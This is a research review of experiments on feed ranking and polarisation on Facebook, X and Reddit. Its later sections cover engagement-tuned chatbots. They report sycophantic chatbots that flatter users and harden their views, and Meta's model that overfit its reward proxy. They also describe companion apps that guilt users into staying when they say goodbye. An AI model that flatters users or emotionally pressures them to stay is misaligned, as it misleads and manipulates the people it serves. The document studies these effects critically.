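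Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People then spent much less time on both apps, which suggests that the ranking had been holding their attention. According to Iyer's summary in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the share of uncivil content on Facebook fell by almost half, but the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. It is therefore hard to say whether Facebook's ranking had raised or lowered the quality of what people read. Switching to chronological feeds had no significant effect on affective polarisation, polarisation over issues, political knowledge or turnout.

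Another experiment removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Resharing helps posts go viral, and the researchers expected that removing these posts would reduce how much inflammatory material people saw. Participants saw less from untrustworthy sources, but also less political news. Polarisation again did not change significantly. Participants knew less about the news, by 0.07 standard deviations according to Cunningham's (2023) blog post reviewing the experiments.

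In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the common worry that people hear only from their own side. The median American user got 50.4 percent of their Facebook feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7 percent of it from the other side. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of it from like-minded sources.

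The experiment had 23,377 participants. The researchers chose half of them at random and moved posts from like-minded sources further down their feeds, which cut the share of such posts from 53.7 to 36.2 percent. The share from the other side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, and sources with no clear leaning accounted for the rest of the change. These participants spent about as long on Facebook as before. When they saw a like-minded post, they were more likely to engage with it than the control group was. Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, which included affective polarisation, the extremity of people's views and belief in false claims.

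On a typical day, people in the treatment group saw 92 posts from like-minded sources instead of 143. In the chronological-feed experiment, 14 percent of the posts in an ordinary Facebook feed were political. If the same share applied to the 51 missing posts, each person saw only about seven fewer political posts a day from their own side. The rest would have been non-political posts, such as holiday photographs from friends with similar politics.

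In July 2026 the project published another experiment from the same election. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, cut by about 70 percent the content people saw from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation. Most users had previously seen very little of this content. They too found no measurable effects on their chosen outcomes, even among people who had seen a lot of it.

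### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

The control group in the chronological-feed experiment saw Facebook's ordinary feed, but Meta changed that feed during the experiment. Around election day, 3 November, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. In other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election. That period overlapped with roughly the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks.

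Guess and colleagues had reported that the untrustworthy share was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's is about 59. If the measures lowered the ranked feed's share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, which is still lower than the chronological feed's share, but by 22 percent instead of 41. This is a rough calculation, and the true correction could be quite different, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the dates only partly match.

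This objection is serious for the finding about untrustworthy content but weaker for the finding about hostility. Bagchi and colleagues counted how often users viewed news and had no data on attitudes. If cutting untrustworthy sources by 70 percent had no detectable effect on attitudes, a 24 percent change probably didn't have a large one. The measures may have altered the feed in other ways, though, and Meta hasn't published what most of them did or exactly when. Its ordinary feed in a quieter year could have been more hostile than the one the control group saw.

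The dispute also shows how much such experiments depend on the company. Even when academics register their plans in advance, a platform can change its ranking halfway through without telling anyone. Iyer reports that the project's rapporteur, a professor who observed the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that made the researchers less independent. A misinformation researcher warns in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that platforms may use the latest result to clear themselves of blame.

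### How much the null results rule out

In the three experiments published in 2023, the estimated effects on affective polarisation were all below 0.03 standard deviations, with margins of error of about the same size. Cunningham compares this with the rise in affective polarisation across the United States, which was about 1.1 standard deviations over forty years. The experiments reduced the political content one person saw on Facebook by about 15 percent, for an average of six weeks before the surveys, while that person's friends and family carried on as usual. Allowing for such differences, Cunningham roughly guesses that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times larger than anything these experiments would detect. Twenty times 0.03 would be 0.6 standard deviations, more than half of the forty-year rise.

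Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise in American polarisation, which began about twenty years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to be online. Other rich countries adopted the same platforms without a consistent increase, and Americans also get much partisan material from cable television and talk radio. The null results do not rule out a large effect, but this other evidence makes one unlikely.

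Nyhan and colleagues also say that removing like-minded content may not have the opposite effect of adding it. They chose to reduce it for ethical reasons. People who have spent years seeing like-minded posts may keep the views they formed even after those posts become rarer.

### Moving hostile posts on X

Changing who a post comes from, or when it appears, affects hostile content only indirectly. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that targeted hostile posts directly. *Science* published the work in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their For You feed on X before it reached the screen, so the researchers did not need X's permission.

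A language model checked every political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and biased reading of facts. Posts with at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 American participants completed it. Feeds were altered only during the last seven days. In one group of 727 people, a random half had hostile posts pushed far down the feed. In a separate group of 529, a random half had extra hostile posts added. Afterwards, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers estimated that each change was about as large as three years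 of the national trend. People also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw more hostile posts, and less when they saw fewer, but these differences had faded by the final survey.

The two treatments changed participants' feelings by about the same amount, although they changed the feed by different amounts. Participants looked at an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile. The first treatment removed about 15 of those, and the second added about 4. This fits the suggestion that adding hostile posts has more effect per post than removing them, but the margins of error are too wide to be confident. The effect of removing hostile posts could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

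About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The treatments did not significantly affect time spent, likes or reposts. Hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, though political posts got more than non-political ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hostile posts make people more hostile, at least for a week before an election. It is weaker evidence about engagement ranking, because the researchers chose posts for their content and did not change the rest of X's formula. The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues provides some of the missing evidence, since it found more hostility between political sides in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

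### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's ranking directly in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological one. The researchers, who worked independently of X, randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

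About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed beforehand, and the rest the chronological one. The researchers could therefore test both switching the ranking off for people who were used to it and switching it on for people who weren't.

Switching on X's ranked feed changed some political opinions. Among the 1,206 participants who began on the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7 points). They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably, and they engaged more with X. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these opinions, and neither switch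 affected which party people supported or how polarised their feelings were.

Gauthier and colleagues traced the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and some users start following them. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. A chronological feed shows posts from every followed account, so these activists would still appear if the user switched back. At the end of the experiment, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of participants who had started on that setting. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for those who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. People who had used the ranked feed for years already followed accounts they had found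 through it, so switching the ranking off left much of its influence in place.

This may also explain the null result from Facebook's chronological feed experiment, because its users had already spent years with ranked feeds. Such an experiment estimates the effect of removing ranking now, and can miss the effects that ranking has already had.

But the two groups on X had chosen different feeds before the experiment, and users of the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Weighting the results to even out such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, could still explain some of it. The effects also seem to come mostly from Republicans and independents. The experiment covered only one platform in one year, under an owner with political interests of his own. A feed that promoted both sides' activists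 equally might not change average opinion.

The contents of each feed are more direct evidence about quality. News organisations supplied about 27 percent of the posts in participants' chronological feeds and 11 percent in their ranked feeds. The ranked feeds had more posts from political activists (27 percent, compared with 22) and from entertainment accounts (52 percent, compared with 42). Activists may argue well, but usually for one side, and often about events that a reporter had to establish first. The ranked feed held people's attention better but gave them less reporting to reason from.

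### Five other ways to rank a feed

Some researchers have proposed "bridging" as an alternative to ranking by engagement. A bridging system promotes items that people on opposing sides both value. Suppose drivers would give one post about the high street 5 out of 5 and cyclists would give it 1, while a second post would get 3 from drivers and 4 from cyclists. Their average ratings are close, at 3 and 3.5. A bridging system can instead score each post by its lower rating, which gives 1 and 3, so a post that delights one side but infuriates the other scores poorly. X already uses a similar principle to decide which Community Notes, corrections written by its users, to display.

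Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings, three of which they picked from competition entries. They too used a browser extension, in this case to alter feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 American users to one of the five rankings or to a control group. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk marking those that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

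| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarisation | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a report that Texas makes more solar power than California | −0.020 | −0.064* |
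| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15 percent of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Taken together, the rankers reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with a rise of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that rise. The 1.5-degree change falls just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold, but the change in the wider index, which also covers how comfortable people are with having friends from each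 party, is significant.

Of the five, Diverse Approval is the purest example of bridging, and it had the smallest estimated effect. The estimates are too imprecise to rank them, but they give no reason to think that approval from both sides is a better signal than the absence of insults or the presence of news.

The gap seems to have narrowed partly because people felt less warm towards their own side, as well as warmer towards the other. General trust in other people also rose, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. This is encouraging because deliberation depends partly on such trust.

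The effects on time spent differed by platform. Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These changes are small, though on their computers participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X. The increase on X is surprising because, if its feed were perfectly tuned to hold people's attention, any change would reduce the time they spent there. It suggests that X could reduce hostility without losing its users' attention.

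Participants reported a worse experience overall when asked whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they thought bad for the world. Two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, account for most of the decline. News can be upsetting, and these rankers may also have displaced posts that people cared about. Of the two rankers that clearly reduced polarisation, one also made the feed less pleasant, while the other, which moved toxic posts down, had no significant effect on experience.

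None of the rankers improved news knowledge, not even the one that added news. Participants judged which of five headlines, drawn from the top stories of the previous fortnight, were true. Many may have known these stories from elsewhere, so a quiz about less prominent stories might have given a different result.

The experiment may underestimate what the rankers could do, because the extension worked only on computers and people mostly use social media on their phones. One reason for caution is that only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered the last survey, although those who left did not differ noticeably between the treatment and control groups. Another is that Google's Jigsaw unit, which built the software behind the first two rankers, helped to pay for the study.

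### Rewarding engagement in a controlled experiment

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) varied how much a platform rewards engagement, whereas the browser experiments had changed only the content of feeds. They built a small news site for the study. Each visitor saw ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions ranging from strongly left to strongly right. The visitor clicked on one, read it, and said whether they would like or share it. The site then updated the order for the next visitor.

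In a first experiment in 2025, 432 Americans saw articles in random order. They were somewhat more likely to click on articles near the top and on those that matched their own politics. After clicking, people at either political extreme liked or shared the article about half the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent of the time for moderates and centrists.

A second experiment, with 1,534 people, compared two ways of ordering the list. In the neutral version, every click added one point to an article and everybody saw the same order. In the other, a like or share added 100 more points, and participants on the left, in the centre and on the right each had a separate list that only their own group's clicks affected.

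The reward gives some readers more influence than others. If someone with extreme views likes or shares half of what they click on, each click adds 1 + 100 × 0.5 = 51 points on average. A moderate who does so 35 percent of the time adds 1 + 100 × 0.35 = 36. Articles that appeal to the extremes therefore rise to the top of the list, and some moderates click on them because they are ranked so high.

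With the reward and separate lists, readers on the left and right clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 percent more often and on centrist articles about 15 to 20 percent less often. Centrist articles moved down from an average position of 2.4 out of ten in the neutral version to 3.9 on the left's list and 5.5 on the right's.

D'Ignazi and colleagues changed the reward and the separate lists together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In their simulations, both had an effect, but that of separate lists was stronger. The reward was also extreme, with a like or share counting for a hundred times as much as a click. By comparison, X's August 2026 weights gave a reply ten times the value of a like. They also measured what people clicked on, not what they came to believe. The result is still useful because it shows how engagement ranking could lower quality without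 affecting overlap. Everyone read about the same event, but more of them read only their own side's account.

### Less hostility is not better deliberation

Deliberation can get worse as affective polarisation falls, and improve as it rises. Suppose a feed stops showing a town's residents anything about the high street. Shopkeepers and cyclists forget their quarrel and rate each other five degrees warmer, and the council decides on its plan for the street without hearing from either group. Now suppose the feed shows each group the other's best arguments instead. The shopkeepers learn that many cyclists know the plan will reduce the shops' trade and want it anyway. The shopkeepers may end up angrier, but they now know which arguments they have to answer.

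Something like the first case happened on a small scale in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. From mid-November 2024, Diverse Approval excluded posts about city and state politics because its designers wanted material of national interest. A post about a town's high street could not have qualified, however fair it was to both sides. Bridging may also disadvantage small groups. A complaint that matters greatly to a few hundred tenants but bores both Republicans and Democrats will score badly with each, although these tenants are the people who need a wider audience.

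Stray and colleagues say they aim to make conflict constructive rather than remove it. They acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarisation weakens support for democratic norms. Affective polarisation is also, at best, an indirect sign of how well people argue.

A change of opinion doesn't by itself show that a feed has harmed deliberation. The people who came to care more about inflation after seven weeks on X's ranked feed may have seen a good argument, or may just have seen the subject many times. Only the second would count against the feed, and a survey of priorities doesn't show which one happened.

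A few questions in these studies come closer to measuring the exchange of reasons. Stray and colleagues asked whether participants found it hard to see things from the other party's point of view, and whether they thought it important to try. The rankers had no significant effect on the answers. The 2018 Facebook deactivation experiment asked people how often they had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. In Cunningham's reanalysis, this question showed by far the largest effect in the study's polarisation index. Leaving Facebook narrowed the gap between how often people saw their own side's view and how often they saw the other's. Without that question, the effect on the index halves and is no longer significant. The best-known evidence that Facebook polarises people may therefore be evidence that it gave them a one-sided supply of reasons. That is arguably the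 more important finding for deliberation, but it relies on people's memories of four weeks of news.

Scoring the reasons themselves is difficult. Two of the five rankers used software that rates comments for reasoning, among other qualities. Stray and colleagues dropped a planned rating for nuance because it mostly picked out long comments. They used the remaining ratings to arrange feeds, not to judge whether participants argued better as a result. They also collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote over the six months, and plan to report how toxic these were, which is another measure of hostility. Human readers could use the same material to judge whether people gave reasons for what they said and answered other people's reasons.

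### One person's feed and everybody's

Like the deactivation studies, all the field experiments left everyone else's feed unchanged. Iyer notes that this affected even what participants saw, because those with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends who were reacting to posts in ranked feeds. If a platform changed everyone's feed, a user who saw fewer insults might pass fewer on, so her friends would see fewer too. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which less polarised people liked and shared less polarising content, and they expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their own experiment could detect.

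Stray and colleagues think the effect on people who write posts could be even larger, since they have no reason to adapt to a small test. Whether they would respond by arguing better is less certain. Software meant to reward compassion and curiosity rewards the words that usually go with them, and a campaign team can quickly learn to use those words, for example by opening each attack with a sentence about how much it respects the other side. The five rankers did not face this problem because almost nobody writing the posts knew about them.

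## Generative systems built to hold attention

A chatbot writes each reply for the person who will read it, so a company that wants longer conversations can train the chatbot to write replies that prolong them. The argument's first claim covers systems that generate content as well as those that select it, but nearly all the evidence so far has come from feeds.

### How Meta tunes a chatbot for engagement

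Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the models behind these characters. Meta started from Llama 3.1, its general-purpose language model, and produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, with the public launch about halfway through. The stated goal was to raise engagement.

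In 2023 the company behind the companion app Chai published a method that used people's behaviour to predict which of a chatbot's possible replies would keep them chatting, and discarded the weaker ones. The company reported that this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 percent.

Engineers can't train a model on engagement directly. They learn how much people chatted only after days of use, and no formula connects that total to the wording of one reply. Meta therefore trained other models to stand in for engagement. The most important is a preference model. Paid annotators read a conversation and two possible replies, and choose the more engaging one. From many such choices, the preference model learns to give any reply a score, and the difference between two scores implies how often annotators would prefer one reply to the other:

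probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a user tells a character that she has had a bad day. The reply "What happened?" scores 1.2, and a reply advising an early night scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that annotators will choose the question about 73 percent of the time.

Smaller models predict what real users will do after a reply. Meta tried several of these predictions and kept two: the chance that the user gives a thumbs-up and the chance that they continue the conversation within ten minutes.

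The training then has two main stages. In the first, Meta takes a large sample of real conversations, has its models write several replies to each, and keeps the highest-scoring reply if it passes a threshold. The predictions about thumbs-ups and continued chatting help to rank the replies. The chatbot then learns to imitate the replies Meta kept. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new replies and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Here Meta relies on the preference model, because the predictions of user behaviour had turned out to be easy to exploit.

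Finally, Meta tests each new version on a random group of users in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10 percent of traffic on the new model and 10 percent on the old one. It reports two results, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engages at all. If users of the old model chatted on 25 percent of days and users of the new one on 27.2 percent, breadth would be 8.8 percent higher. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at least once. Nie and colleagues do not say whether they measure that amount in messages, minutes or something else.

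Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both breadth and depth. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth, each compared with the model in use at the time. These gains are good evidence that the training worked as intended.

The exception was version 12, which left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9 percent. Its replies beat the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time when scored by the preference model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7 percent of the time when scored by the one trained on internal conversations. The chatbot had overfitted to the first preference model, partly, it seems, by using a lot of emojis. Meta now treats any win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

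This safeguard only protects against a poor proxy for engagement, so a new version that kept people chatting for longer than they would choose on reflection would still pass. A week is also too short to find out whether people later regretted the time.

Some of the gains probably came from a better product, though. Over the first eight versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent. The chatbot also became less likely to lecture people or refuse harmless requests. Someone who chats longer because a character has stopped lecturing her may be glad to do so. The report therefore establishes the first claim for one large chatbot product, but is not in itself evidence of capture.

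### How a chatbot learns to flatter

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests that an easy way to see this is to ask a chatbot whether films are getting longer, then whether they are getting shorter. It is likely to agree both times.

A model can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One change in the update rewarded the model for replies like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with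 them, so the extra reward probably favoured agreement. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked harmless, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem, as none of its release checks covered sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model, and it scored well on standard evaluations, but a few expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model because users had reacted positively. The company was trying to please people and misread what their approval meant.

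Meta ran into a related problem with thumbs-ups. Nie and colleagues found that people tend to give them at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is saying thank you and good night, so a model trained to earn them would learn to produce pleasantries. Both cases fit the wider complaint in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) that developers train chatbots on users' satisfaction in the moment, and so miss effects that build up over months.

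Flattery may bring people back to an app, and it may also change how they treat those who disagree with them. It is not capture in itself, since a person can enjoy a compliment and close the app.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps sell friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character. Many users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a clear sign that they want to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond. In 200 trials on each app, they had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye.

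On five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies to a goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay, with rates ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the companion would suffer. A few described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellbeing app called Flourish, did this in none of its 200 replies, so companion apps can evidently be built without this behaviour.

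De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the pressure keeps people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. After a polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest increase in engagement as 14-fold, which is accurate but makes an extra 82 seconds sound longer than it is.

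All five kinds of pressure kept people longer, and enjoyment didn't explain why. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger explained some of the extra messages, because people wrote back to complain. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a message of this kind, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

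This evidence comes closest to the definition of capture. The person has announced a decision to stop, and a particular message explains why she hasn't. However, the experimenters had told participants to say goodbye, so the decision was not really theirs, and some may have been happy to chat for another minute. The tests of real apps used software in place of human users, and software loses nothing by staying. Measuring how long real users stay after trying to leave would require a company's own records.

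The audit can't show whether the companies intended any of this. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, many of which users had written, and a clingy character may be following its description. Training could also produce clinginess by accident. Suppose "Sleep well" leads to another message within ten minutes 5 percent of the time, and "Wait, can I tell you something first?" does so 60 percent of the time. A system that selects the reply most likely to get another message will choose the second, even if nobody wrote a rule about goodbyes. Meta kept the predicted chance of another message out of its reinforcement learning because it was an unreliable reward, which also reduces the danger.

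Flattery and attachment can also occur together over much longer periods. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50 percent longer.

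This is a correlation with at least two possible explanations. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic. The chatbots often followed the user's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within three messages. The sample is also very unusual, since many of the 19 came through a support group for people harmed by chatbots and some had appeared in news stories. Their logs show what can happen in severe cases, but not how often it happens.

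### Feeds of generated content

Generative models can also supply the content of feeds. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-made videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making such videos and scrolling through other people's. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the Sora app. This suggests that a feed made entirely by AI doesn't automatically hold people's attention, though the closure may reflect the cost of generating video as much as any loss of interest.

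Ordinary feeds probably matter more, because people already use them. Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account in late 2025 and judged that 104 of the first 500 short videos it saw, or 21 percent, were low-quality AI output. Of 15,000 of the most popular channels around the world, it found that 278, or about 2 percent, published only such videos. These counts only justify further investigation, because they come from a firm with a product to promote and depend on its own idea of low quality. A new account also has no viewing history, so it may be shown videos that an established user would not see.

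As the difference between the two figures illustrates, AI-made videos can account for different shares of the videos produced, the videos people are shown and the time people spend watching. Suppose AI produces half of the 10,000 clips uploaded in a day, but 200 human-made clips receive 95 percent of the viewing time. AI-made clips would then have little effect on attention despite their number. If they were better at holding people's attention, however, they could take up a far larger share of viewing time than of uploads. Measuring their share of attention requires records of viewing time, labelled by how each video was made.

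Meta has a little evidence about generated pictures in chat. When its characters became able to make images on request, breadth rose by 1.7 percent. It rose by a further 2.1 percent with the next version, which could also send a picture unasked when the model predicted that this would enrich the conversation, though other improvements in that version contributed.

Generative models also remove a limit on ranking systems, which can only choose among existing posts. If nobody in town has filmed a clip about parking that would make a particular resident angry enough to reply, her feed can't show her one. A generative model could easily make it. The same model could also turn a dull flood report into a video that people finish, so the effect on deliberation would depend on what the company set it to optimise.

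### What flattery does to judgement

Deliberation requires people to consider that they might be wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in quarrels between individuals. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51 percent of the time.

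Cheng and colleagues next asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Half of them got a sycophantic version. After eight exchanges, this half were about 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In a related experiment, it made no difference whether people thought the advice came from a machine or a human.

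A shopkeeper who has fallen out with a cyclist over the high street could easily have this conversation. But the experiment compared a flattering chatbot with a less flattering one, so it doesn't show whether she would have been more willing to apologise if she hadn't used a chatbot, or had asked her husband instead.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political views. According to Tech Policy Press, participants first gave their views on issues such as gun control and abortion. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate their beliefs, or one instructed to challenge them. The validating chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while the challenging one did the opposite. Participants preferred the validating chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but they considered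 the challenging one highly biased.

Rathje and colleagues separated two parts of chatbot sycophancy and found that validation made people enjoy the conversations more, while one-sided facts hardened their views. A chatbot could therefore, in principle, be warm to its user and still tell her the strongest facts against her position. Changing only the tone would not fix the main problem for deliberation, which is the one-sided facts.

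These results come from chatbots that researchers had made especially sycophantic or disagreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje's experiments. Their own experiment, which included a group that used no AI, had a more reassuring result.

They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 types. Some had correct answers, such as how to update a belief after new evidence. Others were matters of judgement, such as how much income to redistribute or whether to support a public policy. People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

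The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the gap between people leaning in opposite directions narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations. It should have widened if people simply added up the arguments they heard. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected the gap to widen.

Their explanation is that users learn to discount flattery. A resident whose chatbot always praises her ideas learns nothing from its praise for her view of the high street, but she may still learn from it that lorries could use the new delivery bays until ten in the morning. On this account, sycophancy does harm only when a chatbot flatters more than its user expects. The results fit this explanation. The extra-sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by less, and people who used AI at least weekly, who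 should know what to expect, moved closer together than those who used it rarely. Even the extra-sycophantic version did not push people further apart than they would have been with no chatbot.

The experimental results also seem to conflict on what users want. Participants preferred sycophancy in the studies by Cheng's and Rathje's teams, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results can be true if people like some flattery but find more of it tiresome. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models, which were on average about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot and had not become more so over time. Competition may therefore keep sycophancy at roughly its current level rather than remove it.

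Most of the decisions studied were less personal than a family quarrel and less tied to identity than abortion. People may discount flattery about an investment more readily than flattery about themselves. So the evidence doesn't support a general claim that chatbots drive people to extremes, but it does show that a company could build one that does.

### Agreement without discussion

People with opposite views can move closer together after using the same chatbot, even if they never hear from each other. This is not clearly good or bad for the public. Some of the convergence in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment came from better information, since people with the chatbot gave more accurate answers where a correct answer existed. But on a question of values, two people could also converge because both had absorbed the chatbot's opinion.

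*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) calls this danger "manufactured consensus". It cites evidence that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average, and that chatbots are often better at changing political opinions than professional debaters with a financial incentive to win. A newspaper can also lean one way and persuade people, but its readers know roughly where it stands, and rival papers criticise it. ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users by 2026, and most of them can't see the answers it gives other people.

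When many people rely on the same model, what it leaves out could do as much damage as the opinions it spreads. Suppose 900 of a town's 1,000 residents ask the same model about changes to the high street, and it explains the effects on trade and traffic but never mentions disabled parking. Opinion in the town may become more moderate and better informed, but all 900 may also overlook disabled parking. If they had asked one another instead, they might have met someone who needed it.

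Chatbots can also introduce people to arguments from the other side. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tests a chatbot that speaks as a typical member of the opposing party. In one study, Democrats and Republicans talked to it about immigration for five minutes, while a comparison group debated whether cats or dogs are better. Everyone then chose between talking with the other side and spending a few minutes reflecting on their own death. *Synthetic Contact* concludes that conversations with the chatbot reduce animosity. But a polite imitation may be easier to like than a real opponent, who also learns nothing from the conversation.

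### Chatbots as a source of news

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 7 percent of respondents said they had used a chatbot for news in the past week, as did 15 percent of those under 25. Both figures are likely higher now, given how quickly chatbots have spread.

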